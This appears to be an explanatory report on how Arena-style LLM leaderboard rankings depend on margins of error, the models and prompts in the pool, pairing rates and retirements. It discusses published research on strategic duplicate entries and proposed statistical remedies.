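In 2024, Chiang and colleagues proposed a stricter method, using intervals that should all contain the models' true scores at the same time with 95% probability. Ranks based on those intervals have a 95% chance of placing no model below its true rank. In explaining its rank spread, Arena uses ordinary intervals for each model separately and doesn't mention such an adjustment.

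### Two leading models in September 2026

The top of the text board in early September 2026 shows how little a first place can mean. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary of Arena's rankings, gives these figures for 31 August to 6 September:

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1507±5 | 27,189 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1505±4 | 72,099 |
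| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1504±11 | 2,906 |

If the errors in the first two scores are independent, the margin on the gap between them is

√(5² + 4²) ≈ 6.4 points

The gap was 2 points, well inside that margin. With no other information about the two models, there is roughly a 27% chance that the second was actually better. The errors may not be quite independent, since both models faced many of the same opponents, but this is unlikely to change the conclusion.

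Arena's own pages show slightly different figures but the same result. One undated listing has the two models at 1506 and 1505. Later in the autumn, Arena had them at 1504±4, with 45,469 votes, and 1503±3, with 84,375. The combined margin had narrowed to 5 points, but the gap between their scores had narrowed to 1. Fable 5 could then have ranked anywhere from 3rd to 10th, and Opus 4.6 from 3rd to 11th.

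Fable 5.1 had just joined the board in third place with fewer than 3,000 votes. Some researchers distrust scores based on so little data. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a comparison of rating systems. Bradley-Terry was accurate only when each model had about the same number of comparisons, and it could make a newer model look stronger than it was. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, was the most consistent when the numbers were uneven. Jason Mars, one of the researchers, said that beating a grandmaster does not make a newcomer the best player, and that it takes many games to find out who is.

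An uneven number of votes doesn't by itself favour newcomers in a Bradley-Terry fit, because a noisy score is as likely to be too low as too high. But newcomers near the top are more likely to have scores that are too high, since luck helped put some of them there. Three models in IT之家's top ten had between 2,900 and 5,200 votes. By Arena's board of 22 November, Fable 5.1 had lost 2 points and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 had lost 6, while Gemini 3.8 Flash had gained 4. All three changes were within the original margins of error, though three models are too few to show whether high-ranked newcomers usually lose points as votes accumulate.

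### How many comparisons a gap needs

An organiser who wants to know which of two models is better can work out the number of comparisons in advance. The usual standard is 95% confidence, which means a 5% risk of finding a difference between two equal models, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. To meet both, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times the standard error (1.96 for the confidence and 0.84 for the power). The number of comparisons is then

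n ≈ (1.4 / d)²

where d is the stronger model's chance of winning minus 0.5. For a 20-point gap, d is 0.0288 and n is about 2,400. The last column of the table uses the assumed price of $1.30 per comparison from the earlier two-answer example.

| Gap in points | Stronger model's chance of winning | Comparisons needed | Cost at $1.30 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 100 | $130 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 | $3,120 |
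| 5 | 50.7% | 38,000 | $49,400 |
| 2 | 50.3% | 237,000 | $308,100 |

Halving the gap between two models quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. A small commissioned study can easily show that one model is much better than another, but confirming a 5-point lead costs as much as running many such studies.

These figures assume that the two models are compared directly, that votes are independent and that there are no ties. If 30% of votes are ties that count as half a win, detecting the same gap in score takes about 30% fewer votes. Repeated votes on the same pair of answers increase the number needed.

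On a public leaderboard, most of a model's votes come from matches against models other than the one it is being compared with. If two models never meet and the operator compares them only through opponents whose scores are already certain, each needs twice as many votes as the table shows, and the pair needs four times as many in total. Confirming a 2-point lead like the one in September would then take about 474,000 votes for each model. None of the top 300 models on Arena's board that autumn had more than 194,909. Models this close will probably leave the site before anyone can tell which is better.

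### Ranking without assuming Bradley-Terry

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative called DMLRank. For each pair of models, it first estimates the chance that voters prefer one to the other on a given prompt, without requiring those chances to follow any formula. It then combines them into the kind of score the operator has chosen.

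The simplest choice is the average win rate, or Borda score:

Score of A = average, over all prompts and all other models, of the chance that A wins

A model's score can be its average win rate against the other models. If A beats B 70% of the time and C 50% of the time, its score is 60%. This average has a clear meaning even if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Another method, rank centrality, uses an imaginary voter who keeps moving between models, more often to those that people prefer. A model's score is the share of time the voter spends on it. Operators can also find the Bradley-Terry scores whose predicted win rates come closest to the estimated ones, without assuming an exact fit.

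In the first of the estimate's two steps, the researchers train a machine-learning program to predict votes from the prompt and the pair of models. They split the data into parts and predict the votes in each part with a program trained on the other parts, so that no vote helps to predict itself. The program can also use an AI judge's opinion as an input.

The second step uses the real votes to correct errors in these predictions. For each vote, the method takes the difference between the result and the prediction and, like Chiang and colleagues' reweighting, divides it by the chance that the pair would come up. If the program predicts that A beats B 60% of the time and A wins, the difference is 0.4. If the pair had a 10% chance of coming up on that prompt, the correction is 4, before adjusting for how much that pair affects the final score. Averaged over many votes, the corrections remove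 most of the program's bias.

The researchers tested the second step on artificial data, where they knew the true scores. With 1,000 prompts, the average error in the Borda scores was 0.38 without the correction and 0.15 with it. The 95% intervals contained the true scores 17% of the time without the correction and 94% of the time with it. The intervals for Bradley-Terry scores contained the true scores 85% to 90% of the time.

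A version of the method that assumed the Bradley-Terry model was the most accurate when the artificial voters followed that model, but the version without the assumption did better when they didn't. An operator who is confident that the model fits would therefore lose useful information by dropping the assumption.

Frauen and colleagues applied the method to real votes, covering 32,980 Chatbot Arena prompts and 20 models. All three kinds of score gave largely the same order as an earlier published ranking. Bradley-Terry scores differed from that ranking more than the Borda and rank-centrality scores did, but this doesn't show which is best, because nobody knows the true order. The correction had a larger effect on the margins of error, which shrank almost to nothing without it. The researchers consider such narrow margins most likely wrong. An operator who ranks models with a machine-learning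 program and skips the correction could therefore publish a reasonable order with margins that are far too narrow.

DMLRank would be harder to use on Arena's current text board. The test covered twenty models, which form 190 pairs, so it had about 170 prompts per pair on average. Like the other corrections for uneven sampling, DMLRank works only if every pair has some chance of being compared, and many pairs on the full board no longer have any. Frauen and colleagues also warn that the estimates become unstable when that chance is very small.

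## How ranks change with the models in the pool and how often each pair meets

Two operators with the same voters and prompts can publish different rankings if they list different models or pair them differently. Suppose voters prefer model A to model B 55% of the time, B to C 80% of the time and A to C 60% of the time. A beats both of the others, but if all three pairs meet equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first, 24.5 points ahead of A.

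### Why three scores can't fit three results

In the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply along a chain. A's odds against B are 55 to 45, or 1.22, and B's odds against C are 4. A's odds against C should therefore be 4.89, which means winning 83% of the time. In fact A wins only 60%, so no three scores can match all the results, and the fit has to compromise:

| Pair | Voters' actual preference | Bradley-Terry prediction |
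|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 46.5% |
| B over C | 80% | 71.5% |
| A over C | 60% | 68.5% |

Each prediction is wrong by 8.5 percentage points, and the first also gets the winner wrong.

Sensible voters can produce such results. For example, three in eight prompts might be in a language that A handles badly, so A almost always loses on them. On the other five, A might beat B 88% of the time and C 96%, while B beats C 77%. Three scores can fit those rates almost exactly. If B also beats C 86% of the time on the prompts in A's weak language, the overall results match the table. Three scores fit these overall results poorly because they average over both kinds of prompt.

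B comes first because it has the highest average win rate. It wins 45% of its comparisons with A and 80% of those with C, an average of 62.5%. A's average is 57.5% and C's is 30%. When all pairs meet equally often, Bradley-Terry always ranks models in order of average win rate, because the fit makes each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove an exact version of this for reward models, which are programs that learn from people's comparisons to score answers and that developers use to train language models. For each alternative x,

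actual average win rate of x = predicted average win rate of x + λ × score of x

where λ is the size of a penalty on extreme scores. With no penalty, the two averages are equal.

Ranking by average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, an election method in which candidates earn a point for each rival that a voter ranks below them. The Borda count's best-known weakness is that the order of two candidates can depend on which other candidates are running.

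Other scoring methods can give different results from the same votes. Rank centrality, the method with an imaginary voter who moves between models, also puts B first in the example, but by only 11 points. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) proves that this kind of score can rank two competitors in the opposite order from their average win rates when the Bradley-Terry model doesn't hold. It also notes that the average win rate becomes ambiguous when some pairs never meet.

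### Changing the opponents or the pairings

If the operator removes C, A leads B by 35 points. If the operator instead adds an identical copy of C, and all pairs still meet equally often, B's lead over A grows from 24.5 points to 57, because B beats C and its copy 80% of the time, while A beats them only 60% of the time.

Copies of A have the opposite effect. If A's developer adds three extra copies, A averages 53%, because it wins 55% against B, 60% against C and 50% against each copy. B now faces four versions of a model it usually loses to, so its average drops to 52% and A takes first place, even though the developer hasn't improved the model.

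The operator can also change the winner while keeping the same three models, by changing how often A and B meet:

| Meetings between A and B, compared with each other pair | Result |
|---|---|
| Equally often | B leads by 24.5 points |
| Twice as often | A and B tie |
| Three times as often | A leads by about 10 points |
| Only A and B meet | A leads by 35 points |

Voters' preferences are the same in every row. Collecting more votes would not settle which model leads, because the operator would become more certain that B leads, while a second operator whose sampling rule paired A and B three times as often would become just as certain that A leads.

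A ratio of three to one is realistic. Arena has at times shown strong models more often than weak ones. Sargent and colleagues simulate a rule, based on Arena's 2025 description, that gives models in the top 30% three times the weight of the others. Two top models then meet about three times as often as either meets a weaker model. If A and B were in the top group and C was not, A would rank first under this rule unless the operator corrected for the uneven pairings.

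### What happens with real votes

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used a public set of just over 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models to measure how adding models changes ranks. For each model, they searched for the other model whose duplication would help it most. They then added up to ten copies of that other model, assuming that each copy would get the same results as the original, and fitted the scores again. This raised models by an average of 2.7 places. Gains of one to seven places were typical, and the largest was 15, from 19th to 4th.

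The copies added no new information about anyone's preferences. Adding ten copies with identical results changes the other models' fitted scores exactly as much as counting each of the original's comparisons eleven times. The experiment therefore tests the effect of giving some pairs more weight as much as the effect of adding models.

Models just below a tight cluster tended to move furthest, since a few extra points carried them past several rivals. These shifts are the largest that a deliberate search could achieve, and ten copies is a large addition to a board of 55 models, so an ordinary newcomer would probably have a much smaller effect. But, as expected from the A-B-C example, the effect did not shrink when Fleisig and colleagues enlarged the dataset and gave each copy proportionally more votes. They created the larger datasets by resampling existing votes, so this isn't a test on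 new ones. Fleisig and colleagues also tested other ways to manipulate a ranking, including votes cast to help a chosen model.

#### Removing models

The pool can affect ranks even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. Fleisig and colleagues removed whole families of models, such as all the Claude models, and checked whether the remaining models kept their order. The presence of the most influential family had moved models up or down by one to four places. Claude models had the largest effects, probably because one of them had taken part in 14,000 comparisons, more than any other model. Claude 3 Sonnet ranked two places higher when the other Claude models were in the pool.

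Removing a model family also removes many votes, which makes all the scores noisier. To allow for this, the researchers removed the same number of votes at random. Random removal explained some of the movement, but the boosts that some models got from the ChatGPT, Llama and Command R families were larger than any it produced.

They also tried removing one model at a time. For 38% of the models, adding or removing one other model gave a bigger boost than random removals of the same size. This share may be too high, because the researchers could try 54 other models for each one but made only five random removals per comparison, so some of the 54 would give a bigger boost by luck.

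*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* reports larger movements in a set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. Removing the most influential model, which took part in 6.2% of the comparisons, moved 28 others by up to ten places and changed five of the top ten. Some of this movement may again be noise from having fewer votes. In a set of votes on questions about images, removing a model with 14.1% of the comparisons moved only two others, by at most two places. The best predictor of a large effect was how well the removed model was connected to the rest of the pool.

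An operator can avoid sudden jumps in rank by hiding a model from the table but keeping its votes in the fit. Arena does this with models it removes from its leaderboard, because their past results still help rank the others. Readers then can't see some of the models that influence the ranking.

### Entering copies of one's own model

A developer can gain by entering copies of its model even if voters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the main reason the "lottery ticket" effect. Each copy gets its own votes and so has its own chance of a lucky score, and the developer benefits from whichever copy ranks highest. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies instead of one, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

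A copy also competes with every other model, which can help or hurt the developer. Hays and colleagues prove that this effect becomes small as the number of votes per pair grows. On a leaderboard with enough models and votes, another copy therefore benefits any developer whose model has a real chance of coming first but is not certain to.

They then simulated copying on several of Arena's boards, treating the published scores of 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. With a single copy, some models gained seven places or more. Gains were larger on boards with at most 30 votes per pair, such as those for coding and expert prompts. With unlimited votes, all the copies would get the same score, so copying would no longer give a model extra chances at a high score. In the A-B-C example, however, the extra copies of A work no matter how many votes the operator collects.

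#### Asking developers to rank their own models

Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer ranks its own models. If a model then scores higher than another that its developer ranked above it, the operator lowers the first model's score.

Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks the first above the second. If the first scores 1490 and the second 1510, the operator lowers the second to 1490. If the scores are reversed, the operator leaves both unchanged. In either case the developer's best score is whatever the first copy earned, so the second copy gives no advantage. The operator doesn't need to know which models are copies.

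If developers rank their models correctly, the rule never increases the largest error in the scores. But a wrong ranking can distort the leaderboard no matter how many votes are collected, and developers may not know which of their models is better. They may also have a reason to lie. For example, a developer might have a closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight model that could lead the open-weight category. If the developer ranked the closed model first and it got an unluckily low score, the rule could lower the open-weight model's score too. Hays and colleagues therefore suggest applying the developer's ranking only when the two models' margins of error overlap.

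The rule's guarantee assumes that voters follow the Bradley-Terry model, so the rule would not stop A's developer from adding three copies in the earlier example. With enough votes, all four versions would have the same score, so the operator would have no score to lower.

### Fixing the weight of each pair in advance

An operator can keep the sampling rule from affecting the ranking by deciding beforehand how much each pair should count. Sargent and colleagues define their target as the Bradley-Terry scores that best fit all pairs with equal weight. If A and B meet three times as often as the other pairs, each vote between them counts a third as much, and B is again 24.5 points ahead. This weighting works as long as every pair has some chance of meeting.

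To test it, they simulated votes on ten models' answers to real prompts, using a reward model to choose the better answer. They calculated 90% confidence intervals for all 45 gaps between models and checked how often each interval contained the true gap. The table gives the result for whichever gap did worst:

| Sampling rule | Each vote counts equally | Votes reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly pairs from the current top five | 40% | 88% |
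| Mostly pairs with similar scores | 50% | 87% |
| Strong models shown more often, as described by Arena in 2025 | 72% | 88% |
| Chiang and colleagues' 2024 rule | 88% | 88% |

The last rule needed little correction because it spread the votes almost evenly. Under the other rules, an operator who didn't correct for the sampling would have published margins that often missed the true gap.

#### Adding an AI judge

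Reweighting makes the scores less precise, and Sargent and colleagues use their AI judge to recover some of the lost precision. In the ten-model test, they combined 10,000 simulated human votes with the judge's predictions on 30,000 other prompts. When most comparisons were among the top five models, adding the judge cut the average squared error of the scores by 36%. The share of runs that recovered the exact order of all ten models rose from 29% to 36%. The judge could not replace the votes, because for at least one pair of models, intervals based on its predictions alone almost never contained the true gap.

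The gain depends on how well the judge predicts people's choices. The 53% cut in evaluation costs reported earlier came from a separate simulation with a perfect judge. With a judge halfway between perfect and useless, the saving was 14%, and with a useless one it was close to zero. Both tests used simulated voters, so we don't know how large the gain would be on a public leaderboard.

#### Which weights to choose

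With either reweighting or an AI judge, the operator still has to choose the weights. Equal weights are not neutral, because they give a comparison with a model that nobody uses any more as much influence as one with a close rival. In the example, they put B first because of its strong results against C, which matter little to someone choosing between A and B. With equal weights, the ranking also still depends on which models are included, since each new model adds pairs that count as much as the old ones.

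An operator could instead weight each pair by how often people choose between the two models, but would need good data on how often they do. The operator could also score every model against the same fixed set of opponents. Adding a new model would then not change the existing scores, but someone would still have to choose the set, and it would become outdated. Announcing the weights before the votes come in makes it harder to pick ones that favour a particular model.

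### Discounting near-duplicates

Near-duplicate models also enter leaderboards for ordinary reasons. In July 2026, Arena added Claude Opus 5 to its text board at two settings, High and Max. In 2025, it listed several versions of the image model Seedream 4 separately, partly because different companies hosted them. Users may well want to compare such versions, but each added version gives the model family's strengths and weaknesses more influence over other models' scores.

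Procaccia and colleagues reduce this influence by giving less weight to alternatives that resemble others in the pool. If A has three extra copies, each of the four versions could count for a quarter, and B would return to first place. They prove that adding a near-duplicate can substantially change the standard fit's scores but changes the weighted fit's only slightly. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that this guarantee requires people's chance of preferring one answer to another to change gradually as the answers change.

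They also tried both fits on answers that language models wrote to a single prompt, with other language models as raters. Adding near-copies of some answers changed the standard scores significantly more than the weighted ones. The test was small, and they designed the method for training reward models rather than for ranking AI models on a leaderboard.

To discount duplicates on a leaderboard, the operator would need to measure how similar two models are. Hays and colleagues point out that the operator may not have access to the inner workings of commercial models, and that checking for copies by comparing answers may take too much data or computation. Developers could also alter a copy slightly to avoid detection. Even with full access, it isn't obvious how to treat one model run at two reasoning settings if the longer reasoning gives noticeably different answers. Discounting duplicates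 also doesn't help decide whether C belongs in the pool.

### Other voting rules

Fleisig and colleagues borrow another remedy from elections in Nauru, a small Pacific country. A voter's first choice there gets one point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point, so low rankings have little effect. Kiribati uses the ordinary Borda count for some elections, and researchers have documented people there successfully nominating extra candidates to help a favourite. This tactic seems to work much less well in Nauru.

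The leaderboard version first ranks the models by their head-to-head results and then gives more weight to wins by higher-ranked models. A win by the model at rank r has the weight

1 − β + β/r

where β sets the strength of the adjustment. With β at 0.75, a win by the first-placed model counts fully and a win by the tenth counts 0.325. Fleisig and colleagues repeated their search for the most helpful copies at different strengths:

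| β | Average gain from copies, in places | Largest gain | Agreement with the ordinary ranking (1 = same order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary fit) | 2.74 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.63 | 10 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 2.81 | 8 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 4.39 | 12 | 0.852 |

They favour 0.75, which nearly halves the largest gain but slightly raises the average one. The full adjustment makes the average gain much worse. The rule also gives a low-ranked model less credit for beating a leader than the leader gets for beating it, which could make it harder for an underrated model to rise.

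An operator could instead rank models by who beats whom in direct comparisons. In the example, A beats both B and C, so it comes first regardless of how often the pairs meet or how many copies of C join. But when preferences form a cycle, there may be no model that beats all the others. The rule also needs a reliable result for every pair. With 100 votes per pair, an operator could detect only gaps of about 100 points, and even that would take 9.1 million votes for the 427 models on Arena's text board. The board has about that many votes, but they are not spread evenly across pairs, and many pairs can no longer meet.

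#### When pairwise results leave out too much

All these rules use only the total votes for each pair. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, argue that these totals can hide how people's rankings differ, which users need to know. They describe two populations choosing among six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of people rank the models from a to f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The second has ten equal groups, each with a different order. In both populations, for every pair of models, 60% of people prefer the one with the earlier letter. The Bradley-Terry ranking is therefore a to f for both, even with unlimited votes.

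Suppose everyone tries the top three models and keeps the one they like best. In the second population, a is the favourite of 50% of people, b of 30% and c of 20%, so everyone finds their favourite. In the first, 40% of people find only the three models they like least. Replacing c with f would give that 40% their favourite, and the majority would lose nothing because a is still on the list. An operator could tell the two populations apart only by looking at which votes came from the same person.

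Haghtalab and colleagues want a ranking to be locally stable, which means that for every k, at most 1/k of people prefer any given lower-ranked model to all of the top k. In the first population, a list of a and b passes because 40% of people prefer f to both, which is less than half. A list of a, b and c fails because the same 40% prefer f to all three, which is more than a third.

Their method collects several comparisons from each voter, uses them to find people whose tastes the list doesn't yet cover, and adds models for those people. They tested it on simulated users whose tastes clustered around the rankings of 20 leading models in each of the 20 largest prompt categories in a set of Arena votes. When users within a category mostly agreed, the Bradley-Terry lists of the top four and top five failed the test, while the new method's lists passed at every length. When tastes within each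 category varied widely, the Bradley-Terry lists passed too.

Real users may not divide along prompt categories, and the method assumes that each person's preferences are consistent. It also has to choose the pairs while people are voting, so an operator can't apply it to votes already collected. The proven guarantee for rankings is weak. It limits the share of people who would prefer a model outside the top k to about 64/k, which has no effect unless k is above 64, although the simulated results were far better.

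Such a ranking would also change what a rank means. In the first population, f would have to be in the top three, above at least three models that 60% of people prefer to f.

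## How ranks change with the prompts and dates in the pool

An overall score also averages over whatever people happened to ask. Suppose model X beats model Y on 53% of English prompts but on only 44% of prompts in other languages. X's overall win rate then depends on s, the share of prompts in other languages:

X's overall win rate = (1 − s) × 0.53 + s × 0.44

Singh and colleagues found that s on Chatbot Arena was 23.9% in April 2023, which would put X about 6 points ahead of Y. By January 2025 it had risen to 43.5%, which would put X about 6 points behind. The two models would swap places even though neither had changed and voters' preferences within each language had stayed the same.

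### How the prompts have changed

The mix of languages changed unevenly. Russian prompts grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese prompts made up 5% to 7% in 2023, jumped to 16.4% in March 2024, when Chatbot Arena opened a separate Chinese ranking, and fell back to 6.2% by January 2025. Singh and colleagues also note that the shares of mathematics, coding and conversations with several turns grew.

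An operator can change the mix of prompts unintentionally. In August 2025, Google's image model "nano-banana" drew so many people to the site that image requests began appearing among the votes on Arena's vision board, where the models could only answer in text. Arena had to filter out these requests. Redesigning the site may also change who comes and what they ask. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, a study of 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, compares conversations before and after a new interface launched on 27 May to look for trends.

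The prompts change much less from one month to the next. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts Arena sent to Cohere's models in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January, or 9% including close paraphrases.

Coding now has a large influence on the overall ranking. On 22 November 2026, software and IT prompts accounted for 3.09 million of the text board's 9.24 million votes, or a third. Most of the board's votes are also fairly recent. Contrary Research, part of an investment firm, put Arena's total at over 3.5 million in September 2025. If both totals were counted the same way, about six in ten of the text board's votes are newer than that. A model that left the site in 2024 has none of those newer votes.

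### One model, three ranks

Claude Fable 5.2 shows how much a current model's rank can depend on the type of prompt. The table compares it with the overall leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, on Arena's text board and on its separate boards for creative writing and software:

| Prompts | Date in 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22 November | 8th, 1502 | 1st, 1527 |
| Creative writing | 20 November | 1st, 1529 | 4th, 1515 |
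| Software and IT | 22 November | below 15th, at most 1527 | 1st, 1549 |

Fable's low rank for software may exaggerate its weakness there. It trails Gemini by at least 22 points on software and by 25 overall, so the two gaps could be about the same size. But the top models are closer together on the software board, where 15 are within 22 points of each other, so a similar gap lowers a model's rank by more places.

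The change is bigger in creative writing, where Fable goes from 25 points behind Gemini to 14 points ahead. Both models were new, so chance could explain some of this. In March, the leader of Arena's creative-writing board had 1,144 votes and a margin of error of 18 points. If Fable and Gemini each had a margin that wide, the margin on the gap between them would be about 25 points, and Gemini could really be ahead. But a swing of 39 points is probably too large to be chance alone. Fable's first place is less certain, because its lead over the second model shrank from 9 points to 4 two days later.

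Older models can differ even more. GPT-4.5 Preview was 25 places ahead of Kimi K2.5 Instant overall (96th to 121st) but 53 places behind it for software (135th to 82nd). If the share of software prompts kept growing and both models kept collecting votes, Kimi would eventually overtake GPT-4.5 overall.

### When a model leaves before the prompts change

A retired model can't collect more votes, so its score continues to reflect the prompts of its own time. Singh and colleagues simulated what this does to a ranking:

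1. They created four models, A, B, C and D, and two types of task. For each pair of models they chose a separate win rate on each type. B, for example, beats D 90% of the time on Task 1 but only 20% of the time on Task 2.
2. They simulated 1,000 comparisons, mostly on Task 1, with all four models taking part.
3. They simulated another 1,000 in which the mix shifted towards Task 2. In one version all four models stayed, and in the other D left before this second phase began.
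4. They fitted Bradley-Terry scores to all 2,000 comparisons in each version, using Chatbot Arena's own code.

A and D ranked lower in the version where D left than in the one where all four stayed, and B and C ranked higher.

The win rates for B and D show why. Suppose nine in ten prompts are Task 1 in the first phase and nine in ten are Task 2 in the second, and that the two models meet equally often in both phases if D stays:

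| | D stays | D leaves |
|---|---|---|
| B's win rate against D, first phase | 83% | 83% |
| B's win rate against D, second phase | 27% | no comparisons |
| B's win rate against D, whole pool | 55% | 83% |
| Lead that this win rate implies | 35 points | 275 points |

D is never compared on Task 2, so its score doesn't reflect how good it is there, and B misses comparisons it would usually have lost. A's rank also changes, even though A stayed in the pool throughout, because a model's score depends on its opponents' results as well as its own.

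The simulation shows that retiring a model can reorder the others, but not how often this happens on Arena, because Singh and colleagues chose the win rates themselves and made them extreme. A win rate that falls from 90% on one type of task to 20% on another is a swing of more than 620 points. The gap between Fable and Gemini changed by 39 points from all prompts to creative writing. With swings of that size, retiring a model would usually have a much smaller effect.

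It is also debatable which ranking is right. Singh and colleagues treat the ranking with all four models as the true one, but it averages an old and a new mix of prompts, and a longer second phase could change it. A ranking based on the second phase alone would be more useful to someone whose prompts resemble those in that phase.

Arena's reweighting doesn't solve this problem. It can change how much the votes between B and D count, but all of them would still come from the first phase.

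#### How many models had gone

Singh and colleagues found that by spring 2025 Arena had cut the sampling rates of 205 of the 243 public models in the audit to nearly zero, which they called being "silently deprecated". Arena's public code listed only 47 models as retired. The two numbers add up to more than 243, so some models must be in both groups, and between 158 and 196 models were deprecated without being listed.

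Singh and colleagues counted 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source models as retired. The difference is not huge, and it may have arisen because open models were older or weaker on average.

At the time, Arena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if two newer models existed in the same series "and/or" if more than three providers offered something better for the same price or less. Singh and colleagues object that outsiders can't check this rule because it leaves unclear what a series is, whose prices count and whether one condition is enough. They suggest retiring the lowest 30% of each group (proprietary, open-weight and open-source) once the rankings have settled. This would treat the groups more evenly, but retired models would still have scores based on old prompts.

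Arena's changelog now directs readers to a public record of retirements on GitHub.

### When Arena changed which votes count

Arena changed the pool of votes behind its scores several times in 2026, for practical reasons. Each change is a kind of natural experiment that outsiders can use to try to see how the pool affects scores, though none is a clean experiment.

#### Votes from ordinary chats

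On 12 May, Arena began counting votes from comparisons it inserts into ordinary chats. The prompts in these comparisons come partway through a conversation, and more of them involve coding or following instructions. Over the next month, Arena also added votes of this kind from as far back as March and warned that the scores of models active in that period might shift slightly.

On the text, vision, search and document boards, the fit includes the two terms that correct these votes for voters' preference for the left-hand answer and for the company whose model they had just been using. For example, if voters choose the left-hand answer 52% of the time when two models are equally good, the fit treats 52% as the expected result, and the model on the left has to win more often than that to raise its score.

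The company preference matters more because random placement can't cancel it out and because it helps the companies whose models people chat with most. Correcting for it is sensible but may also remove some genuine preference. Someone might have picked a company's model because its style suits their work, and prefer a second model from that company for the same reason.

Neither term corrects for the change in prompts, so a model that is good at coding could rise from May onwards without improving. We can't tell how much the new prompts mattered by comparing the boards before and after 12 May, because the extra votes, the lack of ties and the correction terms arrived at the same time, and the older votes came in gradually. Fitting the two kinds of vote separately over the same weeks would be more informative. Arena has done something similar for images. Since 26 October, its image boards have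 included comparisons made during agent sessions, and visitors can filter the ranking to use only those comparisons.

#### Claude Fable 5

On 12 July, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on its code, vision, document and search boards, using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena gave no reason in its changelog, but the model also changed on 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable on 9 June and suspended it three days later, after the US government imposed export controls. It returned on 1 July with a new safety classifier, a program that blocks potentially dangerous requests and sends them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

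So the votes from June and July were for slightly different systems under one name, and pooling them would have given a score that described neither system. The June votes may also have been unusual. Fable was on Arena's boards one day after its release, so many of its first votes probably came from testing before the launch.

Its early scores were high. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists it at 1665 for code on 11 June, 98 points ahead of the previous leader, Claude Opus 4.7 (Thinking). It also scored 1307 for vision (second place) and 1495 for documents (fifth). By 19 June, its score on Arena's (2026) web-development board was 1654, 61 points above GLM-5.2.

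Arena's announcement didn't give the scores before and after the July change, but we can estimate how much the classifier alone might matter. Suppose it sends a tenth of coding requests to Opus 4.8, and that Opus 4.8 is 100 points weaker than Fable. Against an opponent as strong as Fable, the combined system would win 48.6% of the time instead of 50%, a loss of about 10 points. The classifier would have to send about 60% of requests to Opus 4.8 to erase Fable's lead over GLM-5.2. It could therefore have lowered the score noticeably, but probably not enough to erase that lead.

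Arena did not include the text board in this change, so Fable's score there may still combine votes from June with later ones. Arena made a similar correction in August, when it rescored two versions of the image model Cosmos3 using the developer's own service instead of an outside host's.

#### GPT Image 2

OpenAI's GPT Image 2 joined the image boards on 21 April, and Arena updated its score two weeks later. According to the changelog, the new score reflected "performance across Arena's full user base", which implies that the first score came from only some users. Arena didn't say which users those were or how far the score moved. The first group may have had different tastes from other users, and may also have asked for different kinds of picture.

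Since September 2025, Arena has labelled a model's score "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously before its release. It removes the label once enough people have voted on the released version.

### Keeping the mix under control

#### Category boards

The simplest remedy is to publish a separate ranking for each type of prompt, as Arena does. A growing share of coding prompts then can't change the creative-writing ranking. But each category has fewer votes, which widens the margins of error. Creative writing has about 16% of the text board's votes, so its margins should be roughly 2.5 times as wide as the overall ranking's. Arena's "Expert" prompts have 5.5%, so their margins should be more than four times as wide.

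The mix of prompts can still change within a category, for example if more of the requested stories are in Russian. The ranking also depends on how the operator defines the category. In October 2025, Arena narrowed its coding category to exclude prompts that only looked like code, such as text with formatting marks, and applied the new rule to old votes too.

#### Reweighting the prompts

An operator can instead decide what mix the overall score should represent, and weight each vote to match it:

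weight = share of this type of prompt in the chosen mix ÷ its share in the pool

If 24% of the prompts in the pool are non-English and the operator wants 40%, each non-English vote counts as 1.67 votes and each English vote as 0.79. The scores are then about as precise as those from a pool 12% smaller, which is a small loss of precision.

Reweighting votes loses much more precision when a prompt type is rare. If a model left the site after April 2023, when 1% of prompts were in Russian, matching the 15.7% share of December 2024 would mean counting each of its Russian votes 15.7 times. The model's votes would then give only as much precision as about 31% as many unweighted votes. If it had no Russian votes, reweighting couldn't help.

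The operator can correct only for traits it has recorded, as with census weights for voters. If prompts are labeled only by language, the correction would miss a rise in difficulty. The right mix of prompts also depends on the user, so a software company and a school would reasonably choose different mixes.

#### Time windows

A time window uses only votes after a certain date, as Arena did for Fable. Applied to a whole board, it would remove old prompts and old model versions together. Arena's creative-writing board had 778,043 votes on 3 March 2026 and 1,508,322 on 22 November, so a window starting on the earlier date would keep about half the votes. Margins of error would then be about 1.4 times as wide, on average across the board.

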